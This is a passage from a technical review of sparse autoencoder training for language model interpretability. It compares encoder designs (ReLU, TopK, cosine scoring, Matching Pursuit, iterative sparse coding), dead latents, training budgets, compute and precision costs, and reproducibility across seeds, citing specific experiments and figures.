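The evidence on random seeds has a similar weakness. Brzozowski and Chung match each latent in one autoencoder to the closest decoder direction in another trained from a different seed, then average the similarities. On this measure, aligned TopK autoencoders were more similar across seeds than ordinary ones from early in training. But the average includes dead latents, which may still have much of their random starting direction. If live latents had an average similarity of 0.8, dead ones had 0.1, and a fifth of latents were dead, the overall average would be 0.66.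 Reviving the dead latents could raise it to 0.8 without making the others more consistent. Averaging over live latents only would show how much of the improvement remains.

Since 50 million tokens is a small budget, Brzozowski and Chung repeated the test on Gemma with 500 million tokens and 65,000 latents. Aligned training still reconstructed better than their own baseline and left fewer latents dead. It also reconstructed better than the published SAEBench autoencoders, though those came from separate training runs. The advantage therefore persists with longer training, at least up to 500 million tokens.

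Whether the latents are more useful is less clear. The only downstream test is SCR, which Chanin's audit rejects. Even on SCR, aligned training was consistently ahead only on Pythia. On Gemma, it was slightly behind ordinary training at L0 values up to about 110 and ahead above that. Brzozowski and Chung report no results for sparse probing or absorption.

They also don't separate having more live latents from having better ones. An ordinary autoencoder with 4,096 latents, a fifth of them dead, has about as many live latents as an aligned one with 3,277. If the aligned one still reconstructed better, the constraint would be doing more than keeping latents alive.

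### An encoder change with almost every latent alive

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the latents alive in both autoencoders and changing only the encoder. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, June 2026) did this with a new way of scoring latents.

An ordinary encoder computes an inner product, which grows with the length of the activation vector. Suppose one token's vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a latent's encoder row, while another's has length 50 and a similarity of only 0.3. If the encoder row has length one, the inner products are 9 and 15, so the worse match gets the higher score. Yet most layers of a modern language model rescale the vector to a standard length before using it, which discards most of the information about length.

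Naihin and Stambler replace the inner product with

score = eᵇ × ‖x‖ᵃ × cos(x, w) + bias,

where x is the activation vector after subtracting the decoder bias, and a and b are learned numbers. With a = 1, this is the usual inner product up to a constant. With a = 0, length doesn't matter. When all latents shared one value of a, it settled at about 0.26. In the example, the scores would then be about 1.64 and 0.83 before the constants, so the better match wins. In a second version, each latent has its own a and b. Both versions change what the finished encoder computes, so they are changes of architecture.

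The main experiment trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents and k = 80 on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. Both the ordinary and the cosine autoencoders used the AuxK loss, and at least 99 per cent of their latents were alive.

| | Inner product | Cosine, separate a for each latent |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.771 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.667 | 0.813 |

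The gain in sparse probing is 14.6 percentage points. This is far larger than the standard deviation across seeds, which was at most 0.013, and the minimum of 0.035 for this kind of test in Chanin's audit. Neither dead latents nor reconstruction can explain the gain.

The difference comes from what the live latents respond to. Naihin and Stambler paired latents from the two autoencoders that fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions, but 55,789 of the ordinary autoencoder's latents had no match. The quarter of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for 86 per cent of these unmatched latents' activations, so a latent can be alive and still mostly detect vector length. When they restricted the probes to paired latents, the gap shrank to 2 points.

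They conclude that the ordinary encoder never learns many of the useful latents, but another of their tests makes this less certain. They took trained autoencoders and computed the scores with the other formula, without changing any weights. Sparse probing results then depended on the formula in use, regardless of which one the autoencoder had been trained with. If an ordinary autoencoder probes well once its latents are scored by cosine, it must have learned many of the useful directions. Either way, the test supports the encoder view, because only the scoring formula changed.

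A change to the training loss helped much less. With the inner product, long vectors also produce larger gradients, so Naihin and Stambler reweighted the ordinary loss to even out the gradients. This closed at most 6.8 per cent of the gap.

The gain depends on the model and the task. On Gemma 2 2B it was only 3.4 points. It was largest for recognising languages and computer code, but on sentiment the ordinary encoder was 3.5 points ahead. In the deep layers of older models with different normalisation, such as Pythia-2.8B, the cosine encoder did no better than the ordinary one. A language model rated about a fifth of the latents in each autoencoder as interpretable, so the cosine latents were not easier to understand on average.

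The result also has little bearing on the 2024 comparison between ReLU and TopK. Both autoencoders in the main experiment used BatchTopK. In the 2024 comparison, Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to length one before training, so differences in length could not have favoured either encoder.

### What AuxK can hide

Naihin and Stambler then removed the AuxK loss and trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens from Qwen3-8B:

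| Layer | Dead, inner product | Dead, cosine | Gain in explained variance from cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6% |

On Gemma 2 2B, 54 to 69 per cent of latents died with the inner product and almost none with cosine scoring, which explained 3.9 to 6.7 per cent more variance. In the main experiment, where both autoencoders used AuxK to keep latents alive, explained variance was practically the same. The experiments also differed in width and training length, but AuxK is the most likely reason the gap closed. The cosine encoder's apparent advantage in reconstruction probably came from having more live latents, but its advantage in sparse probing did not.

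In their work on aligned training, Brzozowski and Chung followed the SAEBench protocol but trained for less time, and a fifth of the latents in their small ReLU autoencoders died. If SAEBench's ReLU autoencoders lost a similar share, part of their deficit in reconstruction came from dead latents, and keeping those latents alive could recover that part without a new architecture.

Keeping latents alive can't explain every ranking. Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines reconstructed worse than TopK despite having few dead latents. On SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents but matched the true features less well than the Matryoshka autoencoders, which had the most dead latents at low L0.

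No published work has yet compared an aligned ReLU encoder with TopK plus AuxK at the same L0 and number of live latents, using a reliable test such as sae-probes. Such a comparison would show how much of TopK's lead over ReLU remains when both are trained with effective methods for keeping latents alive.

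## How much more data and computation can buy

Anyone who runs that comparison will also have to decide how long to train, and practice varies widely. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, puts typical budgets at 250 million to 5 billion tokens, but some fall well outside that range:

| Work | Latents | Tokens per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Brzozowski and Chung, main runs | 4,000 to 65,000 | 50 million |
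| Karvonen and colleagues | 4,000 to 65,000 | 500 million |
| Balagansky and colleagues | 65,536 | 1 billion |
| Paulo and Belrose, on Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion |
| Gao and colleagues, largest run | 16 million | 40 billion |

Papers that propose a new method tend to train on the fewest tokens. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), for example, training converged within 50 million tokens at widths of 3,072 and 6,144, although that model also learns how features influence one another over time.

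A short training run favours whichever method converges first. Suppose method A explains 74 per cent of the variance after 50 million tokens and 75 per cent after 500 million, while method B explains 70 and then 78 per cent. A paper that stops at 50 million tokens would recommend A. DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe, which David Chanin found slow to improve early in training, would look very poor at that length.

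SAEBench warms up the sparsity penalty, raising it over the first 5,000 steps of 2,048 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens. That is 2 per cent of a 500-million-token run but 20 per cent of a 50-million-token one. A TopK encoder has no penalty to warm up, so a short run with these settings puts a penalised ReLU encoder at a disadvantage.

### What a run costs

The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of a latent and an activation entry. Running both takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, and computing the gradients takes about twice as much again. With ordinary dense arithmetic, this gives

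operations ≈ 12 × width × activation size × tokens.

Training a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on 500 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, one per token and each with 2,304 entries, takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 75 minutes. At the same rate, 50 million tokens take under 8 minutes and 8 billion take 20 hours.

The language model also has to produce the activations. Gemma 2 2B has over 2 billion parameters and uses about two operations for each, so a full pass takes over 4 billion operations per token, or roughly half that if it stops at the middle layer. Training the autoencoder in the example takes 1.8 billion, so producing activations can take more computation than training on them, but several autoencoders can share one set. Wang and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, on about 500 million tokens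 each, in roughly 17 hours on two A800 GPUs. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to stop a single run at 50 million tokens, though it matters for studies with hundreds of runs.

### Scaling relations

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens TopK autoencoders needed before their error stopped falling. The number grew roughly as n⁰·⁶ on GPT-2 small and n⁰·⁶⁵ on GPT-4, where n is the width. With the GPT-4 exponent, doubling the width requires 1.57 times as many tokens and about 3.1 times as much computation, and tokens per latent fall by about a fifth. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would otherwise have almost no tokens to learn from.

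They also fitted the lowest error that a given amount of computation can reach:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴

The error is the unexplained share of the variance, and C is the computation as a fraction of that used to pretrain GPT-4. Raising C from one millionth to one hundred-thousandth lowers the error from 0.27 to 0.24, so ten times the computation raises the explained variance by about 3 percentage points.

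Some of the error remains at any scale. Their formula for fully trained autoencoders with k = 32 predicts an error of 0.51 with 16,384 latents and 0.45 with 65,536, but each figure includes a constant 0.20 that increasing the width doesn't reduce. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations may be part of the reason.

These fits describe TopK autoencoders. In the same paper, TopK's lead over ReLU grew with width, so using more computation to train wider autoencoders would not help ReLU catch up. Lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee better latents. A wider autoencoder has more directions available, which makes reconstruction easier even if those directions are less meaningful.

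### What longer training does to quality

In SAEBench's TopK and ReLU runs, most of the improvement on many metrics came in the first 50 million tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a small numerical gain can be a large qualitative one, and that autoencoders with more than the 16,000 latents used in these runs may justify more training. A run designed to end at 50 million tokens might also have done better than their 50-million-token checkpoint, which was saved before the learning rate fell in the last fifth of training.

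*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens achieved much of the performance of those trained on 500 million, both on reconstruction and on several downstream tests.

The longest detailed record comes from Chanin, who trained four autoencoders (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100) for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Squared error clearly separated the four and changed smoothly between checkpoints. Every downstream metric fluctuated far more, although sae-probes still separated the four fairly well.

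That comparison unfairly favours squared error, because training minimises it directly and an autoencoder with 100 active latents should reconstruct better than one with 50 whether or not its latents are any good. The clean curves show that squared error is a precise measurement, but they don't establish that it is the right thing to measure.

Because of the noise, a downstream score that looks flat after 50 million tokens may still be improving slowly. Gao and colleagues found that their probing score on GPT-4 kept improving throughout training. There is therefore good evidence that most of the improvement comes early, but not that further training is useless.

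### Getting more from few examples

Budd and colleagues propose PAM-SGD, a training procedure for when data is scarce. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together in small steps. But for any given encoder, the latent activations are known, so linear regression can find the best decoder exactly.

With a single latent and no biases, the best decoder column is

d = Σ zx / Σ z²,

where z is the latent's activation on input x and the sums run over the data. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 on (1, 0.2) and 2 on (2, −0.1). Then d = [(1, 0.2) + (4, −0.2)] / 5 = (1, 0), and the noise in the second entry cancels in one calculation. PAM-SGD alternates between a few gradient steps on the encoder and an exact solution for the decoder, with a penalty that discourages large jumps.

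The first test used autoencoders with 256 latents and MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. PAM-SGD had much lower test error than ordinary training, especially with 1 to 25 per cent of the images. The second test used autoencoders with 4,096 latents and at most 10,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. With a ReLU encoder, PAM-SGD again did better than ordinary training, and its advantage was largest when data was scarcest. With a TopK encoder, it was unstable at low k and did worse than ordinary training even at k = 320 and k = 640.

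The ReLU results are weaker evidence for PAM-SGD than they appear. The ordinary autoencoders had tied weights and the PAM-SGD ones did not, so the training procedure was not the only difference between them. Neither autoencoder was usefully sparse on Gemma, where about 2,000 latents were active per input with PAM-SGD and 2,400 without it, which is about as many as the activation vector has entries. On MNIST, PAM-SGD's ReLU codes were about five times denser than the baseline's, and a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made ordinary training competitive on the full dataset.

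The exact solution also needs a lot of memory at normal widths. It requires a square matrix with one row per latent, which takes about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers at 65,536 latents. For language models, running ordinary training for longer is usually easier, because more text produces more activations.

### A short final stage on the model's output

Squared error weights errors in every direction of activation space equally, though the language model may depend on some directions far more than others. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore also trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output. Their end-to-end loss includes the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change when reconstructions replace the activations.

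This takes a lot of computation, because every step has to run the language model twice and pass gradients back through it. It also prevents autoencoders from sharing stored activations. Karvonen estimates that, for six autoencoders at a middle layer, the computation for the language model could be up to 48 times as large.

Karvonen's cheaper alternative trains on squared error for 475 million tokens and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million:

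Loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL), with α = squared error / KL.

Recomputing α for every batch keeps the two terms the same size. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, α is 400. The total stays on the scale of the original reconstruction loss, so a ReLU autoencoder can keep roughly the same L1 penalty.

The final stage removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in the language model's prediction loss. On Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time, but did worse at k = 20. A very restricted (rank-2) update to the autoencoder's weights gave over half of the benefit. Much of the original error must therefore have been simple to correct, and more tokens of ordinary training would not have targeted it.

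Better predictions did not consistently come with better latents. When Karvonen trained SAEBench's autoencoders for a similar stage of 15 million tokens, the ReLU ones improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR, a test that Chanin rejects in an audit. TopK autoencoders changed less and got somewhat worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that shrinkage may have left the ReLU autoencoders more room to improve. If so, this short stage with a different loss corrected a problem that remained after 500 million tokens of training with the usual loss.

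### Fitting a million latents on one GPU

Memory often limits width before training time does. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, these take about 77 gigabytes, which nearly fills an H100's memory before training stores any intermediate results.

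The interpretability company Goodfire tested lower precision in the 2026 report *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* The main experiment compared eleven combinations of number formats on BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B. Storing weights in 16 bits did essentially no harm to performance. Storing the optimiser's averages in 8 bits lowered the sae-probes score on Gemma by 0.0027, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds.

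In a second measurement, 8-bit averages did increase the reconstruction error, by 23-fold at the start of sequences. The activation vector there is about 14 times as long as usual in Gemma, and training had excluded these positions. Stochastic rounding rounds 3.1 to 3 nine times in ten and to 4 once in ten, so it preserves small updates on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always discard them. It reduced the increase to about twofold and took 1.6 per cent more time.

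With JumpReLU, 8-bit averages also raised L0 from 17 to 70 at the same penalty, because rounding erased most of the updates to the thresholds. In a single shorter run, keeping full-precision averages for only the thresholds largely fixed this. A plain ReLU encoder has no such thresholds, which is a small practical advantage.

Goodfire could train the million-latent autoencoder on one H100 because it used low precision and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds, so training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. But the demonstration lasted only 200 steps and used fewer tokens than the autoencoder has latents, so it provides no evidence about quality.

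Goodfire measured quality at up to 524,288 latents, in a grid of twelve autoencoders trained on 114 to 909 million tokens with 8-bit averages. Sae-probes scores stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, and the test can't distinguish differences that small. The ratio of each autoencoder's error on the unusually long vectors to its error on ordinary tokens tended to rise with both width and data. At 32,768 latents, it rose from 8 to 147 with more data. More training on ordinary tokens evidently doesn't prepare an autoencoder for inputs left out of training.

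### Whether more data makes separate runs agree

If two runs disagree only because neither has seen enough data, longer training should make them agree. Paulo and Belrose found that it does, but only partly. Two TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Agreement rose with training time but fell with greater width or a higher k. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

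*Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistent features, reports a more encouraging figure of about 0.80 for well-trained TopK autoencoders. But this is an average similarity between paired latents, so it can include many pairs that Paulo and Belrose would not count as shared, since they require a similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions.

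Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested the effect of data over a much wider range, using TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and 96 seeds in the main experiment. They call a latent unstable if at most 5 per cent of the other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and stable if at least 95 per cent do. As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

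The choice of encoder and penalty made a larger difference at their standard budget of 1 billion tokens:

| Encoder | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The simple ReLU encoder is by far the most reproducible, and its worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain why. A ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 91 explained 0.856 of the variance, and 0.6 per cent of its latents were unstable. TopK at k = 32 explained a similar 0.862, but 5.3 per cent of its latents were unstable. Reproducible latents can still be wrong, like the dog and poodle blend.

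Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest why more data stops helping. Unstable latents differ from run to run, but as a group they cover much the same region of activation space. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so if several features lie in one plane, many pairs of directions may reconstruct the data about equally well. In an artificial dataset with 80 unrestricted features and 20 confined to a plane, separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

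Using computation for several runs can work better than using it all for one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It had far fewer unstable latents and nearly the usual explained variance. Individual unstable latents also matter little. Removing them reduced explained variance much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The researchers removed fewer stable latents to account for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

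### Which faults of the simple encoder data can fix

More data helps when a latent has had too few examples. A feature that appears once in a million tokens appears about 50 times in a 50-million-token run and 8,000 times in an 8-billion-token run. Longer training also gives slow training procedures time to finish and reduces disagreement between seeds, though ReLU encoders already show little disagreement.

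More data and computation cannot fix shrinkage, absorption or blended latents, because all three lower the usual loss, and longer training only brings the autoencoder closer to the minimum of that loss. Removing them requires changing the loss, the width or L0.

More data alone also doesn't reliably revive dead latents, and it cannot give a ReLU encoder a threshold. The ReLU baselines of Gao and colleagues processed about a hundred times as many tokens as SAEBench's autoencoders and still reconstructed worse than TopK.

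## Whether a one-step encoder is the bottleneck

More data can bring a simple encoder closer to its best possible weights, but the encoder still computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the input. Sparse coding, the older technique that sparse autoencoders imitate, works out the code of each input separately. If sparse coding finds much better codes, or leads to much better latents, then a one-step encoder limits what better training can achieve.

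### Sparse coding as a search

Suppose the decoder directions are already known and form the columns of a matrix D. For one input x, sparse coding looks for the non-negative activations z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

This is much the same trade-off as in an autoencoder's loss, but the algorithm adjusts z directly and needs no encoder. A standard method is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

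z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. Each step compares every latent's direction with the part of the input that the current code leaves unexplained. A faster version called FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 steps.

On the first step z is zero, so the formula reduces to ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is a ReLU encoder with tied weights and a negative bias. A ReLU encoder is therefore like a search that stops after one step, although training can give it better weights than this formula does.

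The earlier example of two overlapping latents shows what the later steps do. Latent A has the direction (1, 0), latent E has (0.6, 0.8), and the input (3, 4) is exactly 5 times E's direction. With η = 0.5 and a negligible penalty, the first step gives A = 1.5 and E = 2.5. After three steps, A = 1.26 and E = 3.7, and after 20, A = 0.03 and E = 4.97. A shrinks because E gradually accounts for the part of the input that first activated A.

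The amortisation gap is how far a one-pass encoder falls short of such a search. In this example, training can close the gap by giving A the encoder row (1, −0.75), which does not respond to E. The gap appears when there are more features than dimensions.

### What a single pass must get wrong

If a third latent, G, has the direction (−0.8, −0.6), an input with five units of A and four of G is (1.8, −2.4). The row (1, −0.75) then gives A a value of 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 instead of 5. A different row could exclude G, but it would then respond to E. No useful row can exclude both, because in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to two directions that aren't parallel.

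A search avoids this difficulty because the correct combination is the only one that produces (1.8, −2.4) using at most two of these latents with positive activations.

A threshold doesn't help either, because an input with 3.6 units of A alone, (3.6, 0), also gives A a value of 3.6. Any function the encoder applies to that number must give the same output for both inputs.

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes that there are N features, that each input contains at most K of them (with K at least 2), and that the network stores them in M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K). It also assumes that the stored vectors roughly preserve the distances between sparse codes, so that different codes remain distinguishable. Under these conditions a search can recover the code, but the theorem states that an encoder made of one linear map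 and a nonlinearity cannot do so for every allowed input.

The proof uses an N-by-N table of the encoder's values before the ReLU when each feature is presented alone at strength 1. The diagonal entries must be 1. If features only occurred alone, the other entries could be zero or negative, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two features occur together, however, their values add. If feature 2 alone gives latent 1 a value of −0.35, features 1 and 2 together give it 0.65 instead of 1. Every off-diagonal entry must therefore be exactly zero. This makes the table's N rows independent, but values computed from only M numbers can form at most M independent rows, so a perfect encoder is impossible.

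The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but that error may be small. It concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, including combinations that may never occur in practice. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs gave more favourable results for one-pass encoders by assuming random codes and starting weights close to the right directions. Under those assumptions, the encoders can identify the active features with high probability, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

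Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit for features that are either present or absent. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of one weighted sum can always give the correct probability that the feature is present. They give the example of wet grass, which could result from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler doesn't affect the roof. This effect is called explaining away. TopK encoders allow some competition, since stronger latents can displace weaker ones, but the latents that remain keep their original values.

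### A two-layer encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also tested more powerful encoders on a language model. They trained three systems on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each system had 16,896 latents and a linear decoder. The first had an ordinary ReLU encoder. The second had a two-layer encoder (an MLP) with 8,448 hidden units. The third used an iterative form of sparse coding with 100 steps per batch.

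| | ReLU encoder | Two-layer encoder | Iterative sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median interpretability F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The last row comes from automated interpretability tests on 500 latents from each system, in which GPT-4o both wrote and tested the descriptions. Here F1 measures how well a description predicts a latent's activations, not how well the latent detects a known feature.

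The two-layer encoder did much better on this test while using fewer active latents and reconstructing slightly better. This is evidence that a more powerful encoder need not produce less understandable latents. It doesn't show that the latents are closer to the features GPT-2 uses, since a powerful encoder could score well by learning many latents for single words. The test also used only the strongest activations, where a latent's meaning is often clearest.

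The comparison was also unequal in computation and tuning. The two-layer encoder has about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the ReLU encoder. All three systems used the same learning rate and L1 penalty, and O'Neill and colleagues say their iterative method was probably poorly trained. They don't know why the two-layer encoder did so much better than the ReLU one.

Another experiment suggests a risk of deeper encoders. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used three features in two dimensions and left one pair of features out of the training data. With an added layer of 256 units, the encoder recovered the pairs it was trained on nearly perfectly but got the missing pair completely wrong, because it mapped every input to one of the familiar pairs. A search avoids this problem if it has the right directions, since it doesn't depend on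 which combinations were common in training. Language models' data is far more varied than the data in this toy experiment, so the failure may be less severe there.

### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

Training with a better encoder also changes the decoder directions, often called the dictionary. To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary matters more, a researcher can train several dictionaries and run each with several encoders.

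Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, did this for image recognition. They built dictionaries of 1,600 small image patterns in nine ways, then trained a classifier on the resulting codes. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| How they built the dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding | One-pass threshold |
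|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 77.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| One pattern per image patch | 71.4% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| Randomly chosen image patches | 76.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Random numbers | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.2% |

When each dictionary used its usual encoder, the sparse coding dictionary beat the one built from one pattern per patch by 6.5 percentage points. The difference disappeared when both used the same search, and even random image patches made a usable dictionary. The advantage of sparse coding therefore came mostly from the encoder.

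But the search wasn't necessary, because the one-pass threshold did about as well as sparse coding with most dictionaries. The threshold subtracts a constant from each inner product and sets negative results to zero, so it is a ReLU encoder with tied weights (applied once to each direction and once to its opposite). On another image dataset, sparse coding was up to 1.6 points ahead of the threshold with the same dictionary, but the system took over seven hours instead of one on 40 processor cores.

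These results are better evidence for choosing an encoder carefully than for making it iterative. They also come from classifiers that combined thousands of features. A classifier can do well on random patches even if no single patch means anything to a person, so the study provides little evidence about whether individual latents match real concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about dictionaries. They generated artificial data, trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, then froze each decoder and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This is a fairly clean test of the encoder view described earlier, because the codes should have improved a lot if the encoder were the main problem.

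Replacing the one-step encoder with FISTA, an iterative method, barely improved the recovered activations when the sparse autoencoder's dictionary was kept. Their correlation with the true activations was about 0.15 to 0.4 whichever encoder was used. Learning a new dictionary by alternating between FISTA and updates to the directions raised the correlation to between 0.75 and 0.95. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the activations almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features. The main problem was therefore the wrong directions in the autoencoder's dictionary.

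TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its codes were nearly as good as those from the classical method. At 5,000 features, both methods failed to find the right directions.

The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders in this study weren't strong baselines. At the smaller sizes, they activated about 90 per cent of their latents on each input, so they were hardly sparse. A stronger sparsity penalty might have given them better dictionary directions. The experiment shows that a solver can't make up for a badly trained dictionary, but it doesn't show that a well-trained ReLU autoencoder would have a poor dictionary.

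O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial data. Running a search on each input gave clearly better codes than the ReLU encoder when they supplied the true dictionary, but adding the search after training made little difference when the autoencoder had to learn its dictionary. Using sparse coding throughout training was over 10 per cent better, which suggests a better encoder matters partly because it helps the decoder learn.

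On real activations, a typical one-step encoder may do almost as well as an iterative method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and then solves for their best activations. In an autoencoder with restricted connections between latents and activation entries, the two methods chose about 82 per cent of the same latents. Solving for the activations reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. The encoder was 2.6 times as fast in this autoencoder and about 11,000 times as fast in an ordinary one.

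Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found a modest benefit on Gemma 2 2B. Classifiers trained on sparse codes from their classical method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 94.6 for TopK codes and 95.6 for the raw activations. The classical and TopK methods differed in their dictionaries as well as their encoders, so the 1.2-point gain over TopK doesn't measure the effect of the encoder alone.

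### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching Pursuit autoencoders put the search inside training. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced them because ordinary encoders work best when features are nearly at right angles, and they struggle to extract correlated ones. The method repeats two steps:

1. Choose the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the unexplained part of the input.
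2. Set its activation to that inner product and subtract its contribution.

After each subtraction, overlapping latents no longer get credit for the same part of the input, so on the input (3, 4) the method selects only E. In principle the method should also suit hierarchies, because it can select a general feature first and then more specific ones in what remains. This was part of the motivation in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025).

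But it never revises an earlier choice. Suppose the input is five units of A plus three of E, or (6.8, 2.4). A has the larger inner product and gets an activation of 6.8, which is too high because part of E lies along A's direction. The remainder is (0, 2.4), so E gets only 1.92. ISTA would adjust both values together and move towards the correct 5 and 3.

The Matching Pursuit encoder reconstructed best on SynthSAEBench but matched the true features poorly. To investigate, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stored the benchmark's features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more by chance. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. Every other encoder explained less variance as overlap increased.

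This is good evidence that the better reconstruction was partly spurious. More overlap makes the true features harder to recover, so a method that relied on them should reconstruct less well. But more overlap also gives a flexible search more ways to approximate an input with the wrong directions.

A simple encoder can have an advantage. Plain L1 autoencoders matched the feature directions best when activation strengths in the benchmark's data varied widely, though it isn't clear whether the encoder or the L1 penalty was responsible.

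Matching Pursuit had the same weakness on a real model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed better than the BatchTopK and Matryoshka ones at both L0 values. They did worse on sparse probing, with one latent and with 16, and much worse on absorption.

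The procedure can explain the absorption result, which is surprising given the method's motivation. In the earlier example, the word "short" has the activation vector s + t, where s stands for "starts with S" and t for "short". If one latent points along s + t, it has a larger inner product with the input than the latent for s. Matching Pursuit selects it first and subtracts it, which leaves nothing for the "starts with S" latent. An ordinary encoder can produce the same fault, but it has to learn to switch the "starts with S" latent off.

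*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each. The faults it examines include absorption. Chanin's results suggest that removing the shared encoder doesn't by itself fix absorption, though the evidence comes from only a few training runs.

The search was also slow, because each selection requires as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder and GPUs can't perform the selections in parallel. The standard version took about 24 hours to train on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary autoencoder. A version with a fixed number of selections was over three times as fast as the standard one and reconstructed slightly better. Chanin recommended Matching Pursuit to people developing new autoencoders, but not as a first choice for interpreting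 a model.

### A search that finds better latents

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, reported better results with a different search. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and for each input the method repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on. It updates these probabilities together, so evidence for one latent can lower the probability of an overlapping one. Later updates can correct early mistakes.

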